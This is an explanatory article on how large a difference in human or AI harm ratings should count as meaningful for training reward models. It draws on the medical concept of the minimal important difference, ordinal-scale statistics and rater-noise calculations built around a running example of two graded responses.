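# How large a difference in harm ratings should a reward model treat as meaningful?

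## Harm ratings, reward models and the smallest difference that matters

A harm rating is a grade, on an ordered scale, of how harmful an AI system's response is. Developers collect these grades from people or other AI models and can use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score that guides the training of a language model. Harm ratings are noisy because raters disagree, and coarse because most scales have only a few levels. A difference between two ratings may therefore reflect chance, or a real difference too small to matter. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem in patient questionnaires since the 1980s. They developed the minimal important difference (MID), which is the smallest difference in score that a chosen judge considers important.

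Suppose five raters grade two responses to the same prompt in whole numbers from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (extremely harmful). They give Response A the grades 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.6. In the same order, they give Response B 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.4. The severity gap, or the difference between the harm ratings of two responses to one prompt, is 0.8. Should a reward model learn from that gap? Four of the five raters graded B as more harmful, and one graded it as less harmful. No individual rater could have reported a difference of 0.8, because the scale allows only whole numbers.

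### How raters grade harm

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, graded eight models' answers to adversarial prompts on a similar five-level scale, numbered from 1 instead of 0. They defined mild harm as minor and negligible, moderate harm as noticeable but manageable, "very harmful" as significant with long-lasting consequences, and extreme harm as severe and potentially irreversible. By these definitions, Response A's average falls between negligible and manageable harm, and Response B's between manageable and lasting harm. Seventeen annotators in the first phase and twelve in the second rated the responses without knowing which model had written them. They produced 82,256 ratings of 5,808 responses, or about fourteen per response, which is more than the budgets for most training datasets allow.

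Some people consistently grade more severely than others, and Ford and colleagues allowed for this by giving each annotator a separate baseline in their statistical model. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability-related harms, the four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet the raters put the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). In the running example, the same five people graded both responses, so a strict rater raises both averages. If different people had graded A and B, the gap of 0.8 could have come entirely from differences in how severely they grade.

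Raters also disagree more about some levels of harm than others. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and they disagreed most on prompts of intermediate to high harm. The running example uses a different scale and different material, but its averages of 1.6 and 2.4 out of 4 are in the middle of the range, where raters have the most room to disagree.

The gap also depends on how the developer combines the grades. With medians, A scores 1 and B scores 2, a gap of 1. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a more cautious rule. Clinicians graded the potential harm of wrong medical advice from none to death, and when two disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe label. Under that rule, both responses in the running example score 3, so there is no gap.

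### From ratings to a reward model

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two or more responses to a prompt and picks the one they prefer. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is common practice and that absolute ratings are more often kept as additional information. Comparisons avoid the problem of some raters being stricter than others, since each rater judges all the responses by the same standard. But they don't record how harmful each response is, because a rater can prefer A to B when both are harmful or when neither is. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, with options such as "A is much better", but developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training.

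A developer can reduce harm ratings in the same way, by pairing a less harmful response with a more harmful one and labelling them "chosen" and "rejected". In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four experienced annotators scored several responses to each prompt on a labelled safety scale, with 5 for completely safe. Those ratings would suit this kind of pairing.

The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has an underlying score r, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

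P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 about 0.95. To train the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number per response, and adjust the whole to minimise this loss over all the labelled pairs:

Loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

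The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further influence on it, much less than pairs it orders wrongly.

This loss does not take into account the size of the severity gap. Suppose the developer turns each rater's grades into a separate comparison on harm alone, and four comparisons favour A while one favours B. Fitted on their own, these comparisons give σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.8, which means a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference would be the same if those four raters had each seen a gap of three steps instead of one or two. If the developer instead averages the grades first and stores a single label, "A chosen", the label also omits the raters' disagreement, and average gaps of 0.8 and 3.2 produce the same label.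 The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so only the other training data and the limited length of training keep the difference from growing further. Some developers have added a margin to the loss so that the size of a rated difference counts, though Lambert reports that this has not become standard.

### Where the scores go

In policy training, a language model (the "policy") writes responses to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers also use reward models for best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both uses rely on comparing responses to the same prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss trains the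 reward model to do. If two responses are equally harmful but the reward model scores one as less harmful, that error can shape a model's later behaviour.

A system that declines to answer when the estimated harm passes some level (the refusal threshold) needs an absolute measure of harm, which a Bradley-Terry score does not provide. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Because the training pairs share a prompt, the constant could differ between prompts without affecting the loss, so a reward of 1.2 does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm. Developers who want a threshold have to tie it to a harm scale in some other way, for example by training a separate classifier on harm ratings.

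*Paved with True Intents* (2026) takes that approach with prompts. Its annotators graded prompts on a four-point harm scale, and the researchers collapsed the grades into a yes-or-no label to train a safety classifier. Agreement on the yes-or-no label was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and 27.5% of the prompts received the opposite label from the one they had in an earlier dataset. The researchers picked borderline prompts that an existing safety classifier got wrong, so these figures probably overstate disagreement on ordinary traffic. They do describe the borderline cases that a threshold has to separate. With a threshold at 2, Response A passes and Response B does not. Two responses rated 2.6 and 3.4 are as far apart as A and B, but the system would refuse both.

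### The same problem in medicine

By the late 1980s, clinical trials were using questionnaires about symptoms and quality of life as main outcomes, and researchers had trouble explaining what a change in score meant. Tests of statistical significance did not solve this problem, because significance depends partly on sample size, and a large enough trial can establish a very small effect (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006, *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*).

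*Interpreting the results of patient reported outcome measures in clinical trials* (Schünemann, Akl and Guyatt, 2006) describes a trial of a psoriasis drug in 553 patients. Shortly after treatment, scores on a skin-related quality-of-life questionnaire had improved by 4.4 points with the drug and 1.8 points with placebo (p < 0.0001). The investigators concluded that the drug improved quality of life, but gave no satisfactory guidance on whether patients would notice the difference. *Health status in the TORCH study of COPD* (Jones, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) reports on a much larger trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. A combined treatment beat placebo by 2.8 to 3.6 points on the three parts of a 100-point questionnaire, all with p < 0.001. The generally accepted minimal important difference for that questionnaire is 4 points, according to *Clinical trial design in chronic obstructive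 pulmonary disease*.

Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*, proposed estimating the smallest important change in a questionnaire score by comparing score changes with patients' overall ratings of how much they had changed. Across three studies of people with chronic heart and lung disease, the smallest important change was about 0.5 points per item on a seven-point scale for breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function.

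Under their definition, patients must perceive the difference as beneficial, and it must be large enough to call for a change in treatment if side effects and cost were not an obstacle. Two years later, Jaeschke and colleagues dropped the word "clinically" from the name, reasoning that the judgement belonged to the patient, according to Flood, Clarke and colleagues (2025) in *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*. Researchers never settled on one name, and Flood and colleagues counted 39 different terms for thresholds of this kind in 318 research articles.

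The idea of a smallest difference that matters did not end the habit of reporting statistically significant results without discussing their clinical importance. *Cross-sectional analysis of the reporting of continuous outcome measures and clinical significance*, a review of trials of non-drug treatments, counted 159 statistically significant results and found no comment on clinical importance for 51% of them.

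### Detectable, important, worth acting on

This history suggests asking whether a difference in harm ratings is detectable, whether it is important, and what anyone should do about it.

A gap is detectable if ordinary error in the ratings is unlikely to explain it, which depends on the number of raters and how much they disagree. Five raters, one of whom reversed the order, provide weak evidence for a gap of 0.8. If 500 raters produced the same averages with the same spread of grades, hardly anyone would doubt that the gap was real.

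Having 500 raters would not make the difference between 1.6 and 2.4 any more important. Its importance depends on what it amounts to for the people affected, which cannot be determined from the ratings alone. The smallest detectable difference is easier to calculate than the MID, but it is not a reliable substitute. Turner, Schünemann and colleagues reached that conclusion after comparing the two on four medical scales in *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*. Precise ratings can reveal a trivial difference, and a handful of noisy ratings can miss one that matters a great deal.

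In the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, patients on the drug declined by 0.45 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of cognition and daily function. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Hazan, Salemme and colleagues (2026), in *How should the results of Alzheimer's disease treatment trials be communicated*, report that experts still disagree about whether the effect is worthwhile. *Lecanemab and Donanemab as Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease* cites MIDs of 1.0 point for mild cognitive impairment and 1.6 for mild dementia, and calls an average difference of about half a point imperceptible. *The search for clarity regarding “clinically meaningful outcomes” in Alzheimer disease* replies that no one has established thresholds for differences between groups, and that half a point on the memory item can separate slight forgetfulness from memory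 loss that interferes with daily life. Much of the disagreement is about whether a threshold meant for one patient applies to an average across hundreds. The same doubt applies to any MID that a developer might use for averages across raters or prompts.

How to act on an important difference depends on the downsides of the action. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* notes that the smallest worthwhile effect is specific to each treatment, because patients weigh the effect against time, expense and possible harm. For a language model, the downsides include less useful answers and refusals of harmless requests. A gap of 0.8 might be enough to prefer A to B in training, where a safer answer is already available, but not enough to withhold B when the user would otherwise get nothing.

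### Patients and raters

The statistical part of the medical work applies fairly directly to harm ratings. Both fields use ordered scales with noisy scores, and in both a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. The central judgement in the MID, about how small a difference can be and still matter, is harder to transfer.

Patients who fill in a questionnaire before and after treatment report a change in their own state, whereas a harm rater compares two texts. In the closest medical precedent, *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms*, Redelmeier, Guyatt and Goldstein (1996) asked 112 people with stable chronic lung disease to compare themselves with other patients instead of with their own past. The MID was again 0.5 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 0.7. This suggests that an MID need not rest on memories of change,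 although the people in that study were still judging a condition they lived with.

Nearly all harm ratings come from proxies, meaning people other than those harmed. In medicine, proxy judgements are considered second best. Brożek, Guyatt and Schünemann (2006), in *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims*, would rely on proxies only when patients cannot decide or prefer someone else to decide, and they note that agreement between patients and proxies is far from perfect. The harm may fall on the user, a third party or a whole group, and it is often hypothetical because it depends on who reads the response and what they do with it. Raters' personal experience also seems to matter. In *DisaBench*, each rater's highest-rated categories of harm matched that rater's own experience of disability.

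For these reasons, the medical figures should not be applied to harm ratings. The half point on a seven-point scale came from patients' judgements about their own breathlessness, fatigue and mood, and there is no reason to expect judgements about harmful text to give the same fraction of the range. If that fraction, one-twelfth, did apply, the threshold would be 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a gap of 0.8 would easily exceed it. No one appears to have published an MID for a harm scale.

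## What one step on a harm scale tells us

A gap of 0.8, or a threshold of 0.33, has a fixed meaning only if every step on the scale is the same size. Harm scales are ordinal, so their levels have an order but the steps between them may be unequal. The move from 0 to 1 may add much less harm than the move from 3 to 4. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that researchers could relabel the levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. Raters can also agree on the order of harms without agreeing on the distances between them. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, gives the example of annotators who rank bodily harm above financial loss, and financial loss above minor inconvenience, but would probably disagree about whether those two steps are equal.

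### A scale with written definitions

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) defined three levels of harm partly by what recovery requires. People recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs intervention by the government or professionals. Severe harm tends to affect whole groups, and recovery takes national or international resources. The dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with answers from Llama-family models. Human annotators working with AI labelled 46% of the pairs unsafe and assigned each of those a harm level.

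| Level | Example from cybercrime | Share of unsafe answers | Moderator's precision | Moderator's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Online pranks, minor extortion | 13.5% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Moderate | Hacking a small business's servers | 72.5% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Severe | Hacking vital national infrastructure | 14% | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Written definitions make the levels easier to apply, but they don't make the steps equal. For physical harm, the minor level covers everyday injuries such as skin abrasions, the moderate level runs from fairly serious injury to a person's death, and the severe level starts at large-scale injuries or deaths. A skin abrasion and a death can therefore be one step apart, while a serious injury and a death can both be rated moderate. Some categories also lack a level. Copyright has no severe level and human trafficking has no minor one, which is one reason a developer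 might want a separate MID for each category.

Nearly three-quarters of the unsafe answers are at the moderate level, although the researchers had told the models that wrote most of the prompts to cover all three levels. The moderate level may cover a very wide range of harm, or the answering models may have tended to produce moderate harm. Two unsafe answers picked at random from this dataset would have the same level about 56% of the time, and a reward model trained on the levels alone would learn nothing from comparing those pairs.

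The moderator's recall is the share of answers at a given level that it labelled correctly, and its precision is the share of its labels at that level that were correct. It separated safe from unsafe answers well, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.94, but it missed more than half of the minor cases. Minor harm sits between safe and moderate, so it can be confused with either, whereas severe harm has only one neighbouring level. Precision and recall don't show which neighbouring level the moderator chose. Rarity may also explain some of the difference between minor and severe harm, since the reported false positive rates imply that the test data contained fewer minor cases than severe ones. These figures measure the moderator's agreement with the labels, not the raters' agreement with each other, but they suggest that a single step on this scale is much harder to identify than the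 line between safe and unsafe.

### From perceived severity to a grade

Statisticians often picture a rating as the visible result of a hidden, continuous judgement. In this picture, which *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (2024) describes for ordinal data in general, a set of cut points divides the continuous variable into categories. For a harm scale from 0 to 4, a rater needs four cut points, c₁ to c₄, and the grade is the number of cut points that the perceived severity V exceeds:

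grade = k when c_k < V ≤ c_(k+1), with c₀ = −∞ and c₅ = +∞

Suppose perceived severity runs from 0 to 100. Rater X's cut points between grades are 10, 30, 60 and 85, and Rater Y's are 10, 45, 70 and 90. If both perceive a response's severity as 40, X grades it 2 and Y grades it 1, although they agree about how harmful it is. X would also give different grades to responses at 59 and 61, but the same grade to responses at 31 and 59.

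Real raters differ in this way. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked veterinary students and practitioners how much harm could follow if a claim in an AI-written answer were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people graded each of 4,068 claims from 1 to 5, and their agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467, which is read like kappa). The researchers estimated each person's cut points, which differed substantially between people but were in the right order for everyone, with a single exception. They concluded that the annotators mostly used the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently.

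Their method was a version of the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied the same family of models to social media comments, in this form:

log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the particular question, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high grades, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from grade k − 1 to grade k. If the values of τ are unevenly spaced, so are the steps between grades. The model adjusts for strict and lenient raters and gives θ in equal units. But those units are log-odds of a rater's choice, and equal changes in log-odds need not mean equal amounts of harm to people.

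The same model can also show that some steps on a scale don't mark an increase in severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate comments from that hate speech project. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds were in no consistent order, so "strongly agree" did not reliably indicate greater severity than "agree". Yet the language models agreed closely with each other, with an alpha of 0.758 on the violence question. High agreement between AI raters therefore doesn't guarantee that each step on their scale marks an increase in severity. All nine language models also marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater.

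### What averaging assumes

Averaging grades treats all steps as equal. The table below shows Responses A and B from the running example and two more invented responses, C and D. The last column assigns the five levels values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, assuming that harm doubles with each step up from level 2.

| Response | Grades | Average with equal steps | Average with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
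| B | 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

C looks more harmful than D with equal steps but less harmful with doubling, because one rater thought D extremely harmful and doubling gives that grade more weight. B looks more harmful than A under both assumptions, and would under any spacing that keeps the levels in order, because each of B's grades, sorted from lowest to highest, is at least as high as the matching grade for A. The gap between A and B is 0.8 with equal steps and 1.0 with doubling.

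Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that averaging ordinal data can produce false alarms, hide real effects and reverse the order of two groups. They say an analyst who treats the grades as ordinary numbers has no sure way to detect these errors, and they recommend models with explicit cut points instead. Other researchers defend averaging when a questionnaire combines several related questions, but a harm rating is usually the answer to a single question. According to Syiem and Velloso, the dispute over averaging continues, though researchers largely agree that answers to a single question should not be treated as evenly spaced.

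Developers of safety systems relate harm levels to scores in different ways. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, assigns evenly spaced values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to its five levels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) learns the cut points between five safety levels from data. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores each answer by its most severe problem instead of adding grades together.

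Kartáč and colleagues raise each grade to the power of 2.426, which makes the step from 4 to 5 worth nearly five times as much as the step from 1 to 2. They chose that exponent so that the top grade would carry half of the total weight if all five grades were equally common. That choice is a judgement about priorities, not a measurement of harm. When they tried exponents between 1 and 3, their AI judges' agreement with the experts barely changed, so such agreement is little help in choosing the spacing between grades.

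### Whether higher grades track greater severity

Rater X and Rater Y both respond consistently to severity, even though their cut points differ. Other raters may use only the two ends of the scale, or give nearly everything the same grade. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed two measures of how well a rater's or group's grades respond to the severity of the items. They assume that each item has a true severity V, which nobody can observe directly, and that each rater's perception of severity depends on V. Unlike the Rasch model, their approach doesn't place all raters on a common scale, because that would treat a group's distinctive view of harm as error.

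In their definition, a rater who responds to severity has two properties. For a grade S and any severity threshold t:

- **Ordering:** the higher the grade, the more likely it is that the item's severity exceeds the threshold. P(V > t | S = s₁) ≥ P(V > t | S = s₂) whenever s₁ > s₂.
- **Discrimination:** items above the threshold are more likely than items below it to receive any given grade or a higher one. P(S ≥ s | V > t) ≥ P(S ≥ s | V ≤ t).

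Since V is hidden, the researchers replace it with a yes-or-no reference label U, where 1 means unsafe. The label comes either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the crowd raters other than the one being evaluated.

The measure of ordering is the monotonic precision area (MPA). It starts from the precision of each grade, which is the share of items with that grade that the reference labels as unsafe:

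Precision(s) = P(U = 1 | S = s)

Y(s) = Σ_(i=0 to s−1) [Precision(s) − max_(0≤j≤i) Precision(j)]

For every grade i below s, the formula subtracts the highest precision at any grade up to i from the precision at s, then adds up the differences. A grade gains credit when its items are unsafe more often than those at lower grades, and loses credit when they are unsafe less often. The MPA is the area under Y across all grades, divided by the largest possible area (6 on a scale from 0 to 4), with negative results set to zero.

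Suppose 10% of the items a rater grades 0 are unsafe, 40% of those graded 1, 2 or 3, and 80% of those graded 4. An item this rater grades 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one graded 1. These invented figures give an MPA of 0.47. If the unsafe share rose in even steps from 10% to 80%, the MPA would be 0.58.

Discrimination has its own measure, the weighted recall area (WRA). The recall of a grade is the share of all unsafe items that receive exactly that grade, and the formula weights it by the share of safe items that receive a lower one:

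Recall(s) = P(S = s | U = 1)

Y(s) = P(S < s | U = 0) × Recall(s)

The sum over all the grades is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen safe one, with no credit for ties. The researchers combine MPA and WRA into one score by taking their harmonic mean.

Simulations showed why both measures are useful. When simulated raters lowered many of their higher grades, the MPA hardly changed but the WRA fell, because more unsafe items now had the same grades as safe ones. When raters gave severe items random grades above 0 and everything else a 0, the WRA stayed high but the MPA dropped. Those raters could tell bad items from acceptable ones, but their choice between 1 and 4 was meaningless. Standard measures such as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, behaved like the WRA and did not reveal this problem.

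### What the two datasets showed

In the first dataset, 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4, the same scale as the running example. The raters came from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each reviewed about 50 of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025, *Just a Strange Pic*). Five trained raters also labelled each pair as safe or unsafe.

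When scored against the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA but a WRA similar to other groups. They separated broad levels of harm about as well as other groups did, but their higher grades did not match the smaller increases in severity under the guidelines. For example, among East Asian raters overall, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between grades 1 and 3. For sexual images, WRA was 0.62 for Latinx raters and 0.64 for White raters, while MPA was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for White raters.

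When Mishra and colleagues compared the same grades with those of the other crowd raters, Black groups had the lowest scores on both measures, which had not been the case with the trained raters as the reference. The researchers suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harm as historically marginalised groups perceive it, and that the written guidelines may cover that harm better. The crowd as a whole was less responsive to bias than to sexual or violent content, but the Latinx and Black groups were the most responsive to bias when measured against the guidelines.

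The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity, again from 0 to 4. The researchers grouped raters by age, sexuality and the importance of religion in their lives, and used the rest of the crowd as the reference. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower MPAs. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, possibly because the comments came from websites that young people use most and these raters knew the slang.

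Even careful raters can have a low MPA as a group, because they may avoid some of the grades or respond to something that the reference leaves out. Wang and colleagues read raters' comments on the images and found that judgements of harm had been influenced by distorted faces, poor image quality, and moral disgust that went beyond the guidelines. MPA may also fail to reflect real distinctions near the top of the scale. If every image that a rater grades 3 or 4 is unsafe according to the reference, moving from 3 to 4 cannot raise the precision, even if the rater reserves 4 for the most horrifying images.

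Mishra and colleagues want developers to use their measures to find where perceptions differ, investigate the reasons qualitatively, and design training objectives that include more people's views. They warn against using the measures to exclude groups that respond less to a chosen reference. To improve feedback, they propose selecting the most responsive raters from every group. This keeps each group represented but favours the members who agree most with the reference, so it could remove some of the differences the researchers want to preserve. They also recommend inspecting the items on which a group's grades diverge before deciding how a reward model should weight them.

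### How severity grows across types of harm

If people could report severity without a fixed upper limit, their answers might show how unequal the steps are. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues tried this with 1,696 people in eight countries in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021). The survey covered 66 types of harmful content, and each person saw 33. For each type, participants could enter any amount for how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

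The researchers capped extreme amounts, rescaled each person's answers to a common range and averaged them across the two questions. In every country, severity grew roughly exponentially from the lowest-ranked type of harm to the highest. The fitted curve doubled about every 24 ranks in the United States and every 46 in India, which had the slowest growth. On the five-point scale, severity rose almost linearly. American participants rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as engagement abuse (posts such as clickbait) when they could enter any amount, but only 1.88 times as severe on the five-point scale.

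These results suggest that a short scale compresses differences between the worst harms, but they don't provide a conversion rate. The ratio of 1.88 depends on numbering the five options from 1 to 5. Numbering them from 0 to 4 would give a ratio of about 2.5 for the same answers. The questions also measured different things, since fines reflect views about punishment and the five-point scale was about being upset. Attitudes to money may matter too. *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment*, a University of Michigan summary of a later survey, reports that people in most countries outside the United States favoured financial compensation and were less keen on removing content. Because the curve plots severity against rank, its shape also depends on which 66 types of harm the researchers listed.

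The countries agreed most about the mildest and most severe types of harm and least about those in between, much as raters in *PluriHarms* disagreed most above the mild end of the scale. The ranking of marijuana sales varied most, with a standard deviation of 15.6 places, compared with 0.5 for engagement abuse. This pattern is partly a result of using rankings, because the rank of a harm that is near the bottom everywhere can't vary much. But for 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. For harms like these, people in different countries may disagree about which of two responses is worse, as well as how much worse.

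### What a one-step difference can establish

Suppose that raters made no random errors. If a rater graded two responses one step apart, the responses would fall on opposite sides of one of that rater's cut points. The rater must perceive the higher-graded response as more harmful, but the difference could be tiny. If the grades were two steps apart, the perceived difference would have to be at least as wide as the level between them. In the running example, only the first rater put Responses A and B two steps apart. The fifth rater's reversed order would, without random error, be a real disagreement about which response is worse.

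When the two grades come from different people, such as Rater X and Rater Y, a one-step difference doesn't even show which response is more harmful. When the same five raters grade both responses, B's average is higher, but the gap of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. Definitions like those in *PKU-SafeRLHF* give a step some meaning. On that scale, a step from minor to moderate means that recovery requires outside help, which matters to the person harmed even if both responses are close to the boundary.

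## Separating a real difference from rater noise

Raters make random errors. Someone might grade a response 1 today and 2 tomorrow, and five other people might have put the gap between Responses A and B at 0.2 or 1.4 instead of 0.8. Medical researchers use distribution-based methods to estimate how large a difference such errors could produce. These methods set a threshold from the spread or measurement error of the scores alone, so a developer could apply them to existing harm ratings. Hislop, Adewuyi and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, found 324 studies that used one, almost half of them together with another kind of method. They also noted that distribution-based methods don't directly address whether a difference is important.

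### Thresholds from the scores alone

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. As a hypothetical example, if the single grades in a developer's dataset have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.5, half of their variance reflects real differences and half is rater error.

The simplest method sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the standard deviation. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of quality-of-life questionnaires, in which the usual fractions were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For the harm ratings, these give thresholds of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.60. By statistical convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.5 is medium. The method assumes that a given fraction of the spread means the same thing on every scale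 and in every sample. It also ignores reliability, so it cannot separate real variation from error.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) uses both the standard deviation and the reliability R:

SEM = SD × √(1 − R) = 1.2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.85

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in one grade. Its formula assumes that errors are about as large for mild responses as for severe ones, but the disagreements in *PluriHarms* suggest that this is not true of harm ratings. The SEM also depends on how the developer measures reliability. If the developer measures agreement between different raters, their differences in strictness and outlook count as error. Measuring each rater's agreement with their own earlier grades leaves those differences out and gives a smaller SEM.

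A gap compares two grades, each with its own error, so the typical error in a gap is √2 × SEM, or 1.20 here. The smallest detectable difference is 1.96 times that amount:

Smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 2.35

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratings of two equally harmful responses will differ by less than this threshold 95% of the time. A single rater would have to grade two responses three levels apart to exceed it.

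Jacobson and Truax (1991) used the same quantities in the reliable change index, which they designed to judge whether a psychotherapy patient had really changed:

Reliable change index = gap / (√2 × SEM)

An index above 1.96 means that the gap exceeds the smallest detectable difference. The two methods use the same inputs and assumptions and always lead to the same conclusion, but the index also shows how far a gap is from the threshold. For example, a gap of 0.8 between two single grades has an index of only 0.67. Both methods treat the steps between grades as equal, so they have the same problems as averaging an ordinal scale.

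### How many raters a gap of 0.8 needs

If the raters' errors are independent, averaging the grades of k raters divides both the SEM and the smallest detectable difference by √k.

| Raters per response | SEM | Smallest detectable difference | Reliable change index for a gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.35 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 2.98 |

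To find the number of raters for a particular gap, set the smallest detectable difference equal to the gap and solve for k:

2.35 / √k = 0.8, so k = (2.35 / 0.8)² ≈ 8.6

Distinguishing a gap of 0.8 from rater noise therefore requires nine raters per response. The running example has five, so noise could plausibly explain the whole gap between A and B.

The difference between A's and B's ratings falls short of the 95% standard, but B is still probably more harmful. If real severity also follows a normal distribution, and the developer picked A and B at random from the dataset, the probability is about 91%. The 95% standard suits a doctor who must decide whether one patient has changed. A developer with 100,000 pairs may reasonably prefer many labels that are right 90% of the time to a few that are almost certain. Relaxing the standard to 90% would reduce the number of raters needed from nine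 to seven.

Nine raters are too few to reliably detect a true gap of 0.8, because error will push the measured gap below the threshold almost half the time. To detect a gap of that size in four cases out of five, the developer needs 18 raters. With any number of raters, about 5% of equally harmful pairs will pass the test by chance.

### Raters who grade both responses or share a bias

The calculation so far treats every error as independent, as if different people had graded A and B. When the same people grade both, a consistently strict rater shifts both ratings by the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged. If differences in strictness account for a third of the error variance (another invented figure), the number of raters needed for a gap of 0.8 falls from nine to six.

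The five raters' own grades also allow a direct check without invented values. Their gaps between A and B were 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.8 with a standard error of 0.49. With only five raters, the standard error is itself uncertain, so the usual test (a paired t-test) requires an average gap of 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. That threshold is 1.36, so the gap of 0.8 again falls short.

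Shared errors have the opposite effect. Raters might all overrate a response because it contains swearing, or all miss the danger in a calmly worded one. If a share s of the error variance is common to every rater, averaging reduces only the rest:

SEM for k raters = SEM × √(s + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 0.2, the smallest detectable difference never falls below 1.05, however many raters the developer hires. Even a thousand raters would be no better than five independent ones. This limit comes from biases that affect one response more than the other, since a bias that affects A and B equally cancels. Agreement statistics don't reveal these biases, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other, and the reliability formula counts their mistake as a real difference between responses.

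### The half-standard-deviation rule

Half a standard deviation has been the most influential distribution-based estimate of an important difference. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich reviewed 38 studies containing 62 effect sizes and found that, with few exceptions, the minimal important differences (MIDs) for quality-of-life questionnaires were close to this value. This was true of both general and disease-specific questionnaires, regardless of the number of response options. The researchers' explanation came from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. People can discriminate to about one part in seven, which is close to half a standard deviation.

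De Vet and colleagues replied that, if this explanation is correct, half a standard deviation is a threshold for what people can detect and is weak evidence of what they consider important. The objection seems even stronger for harm ratings. Two answers about a medicine might differ by one digit in the dose, and a rater without medical training could easily miss the change, even though it would matter a great deal to the patient.

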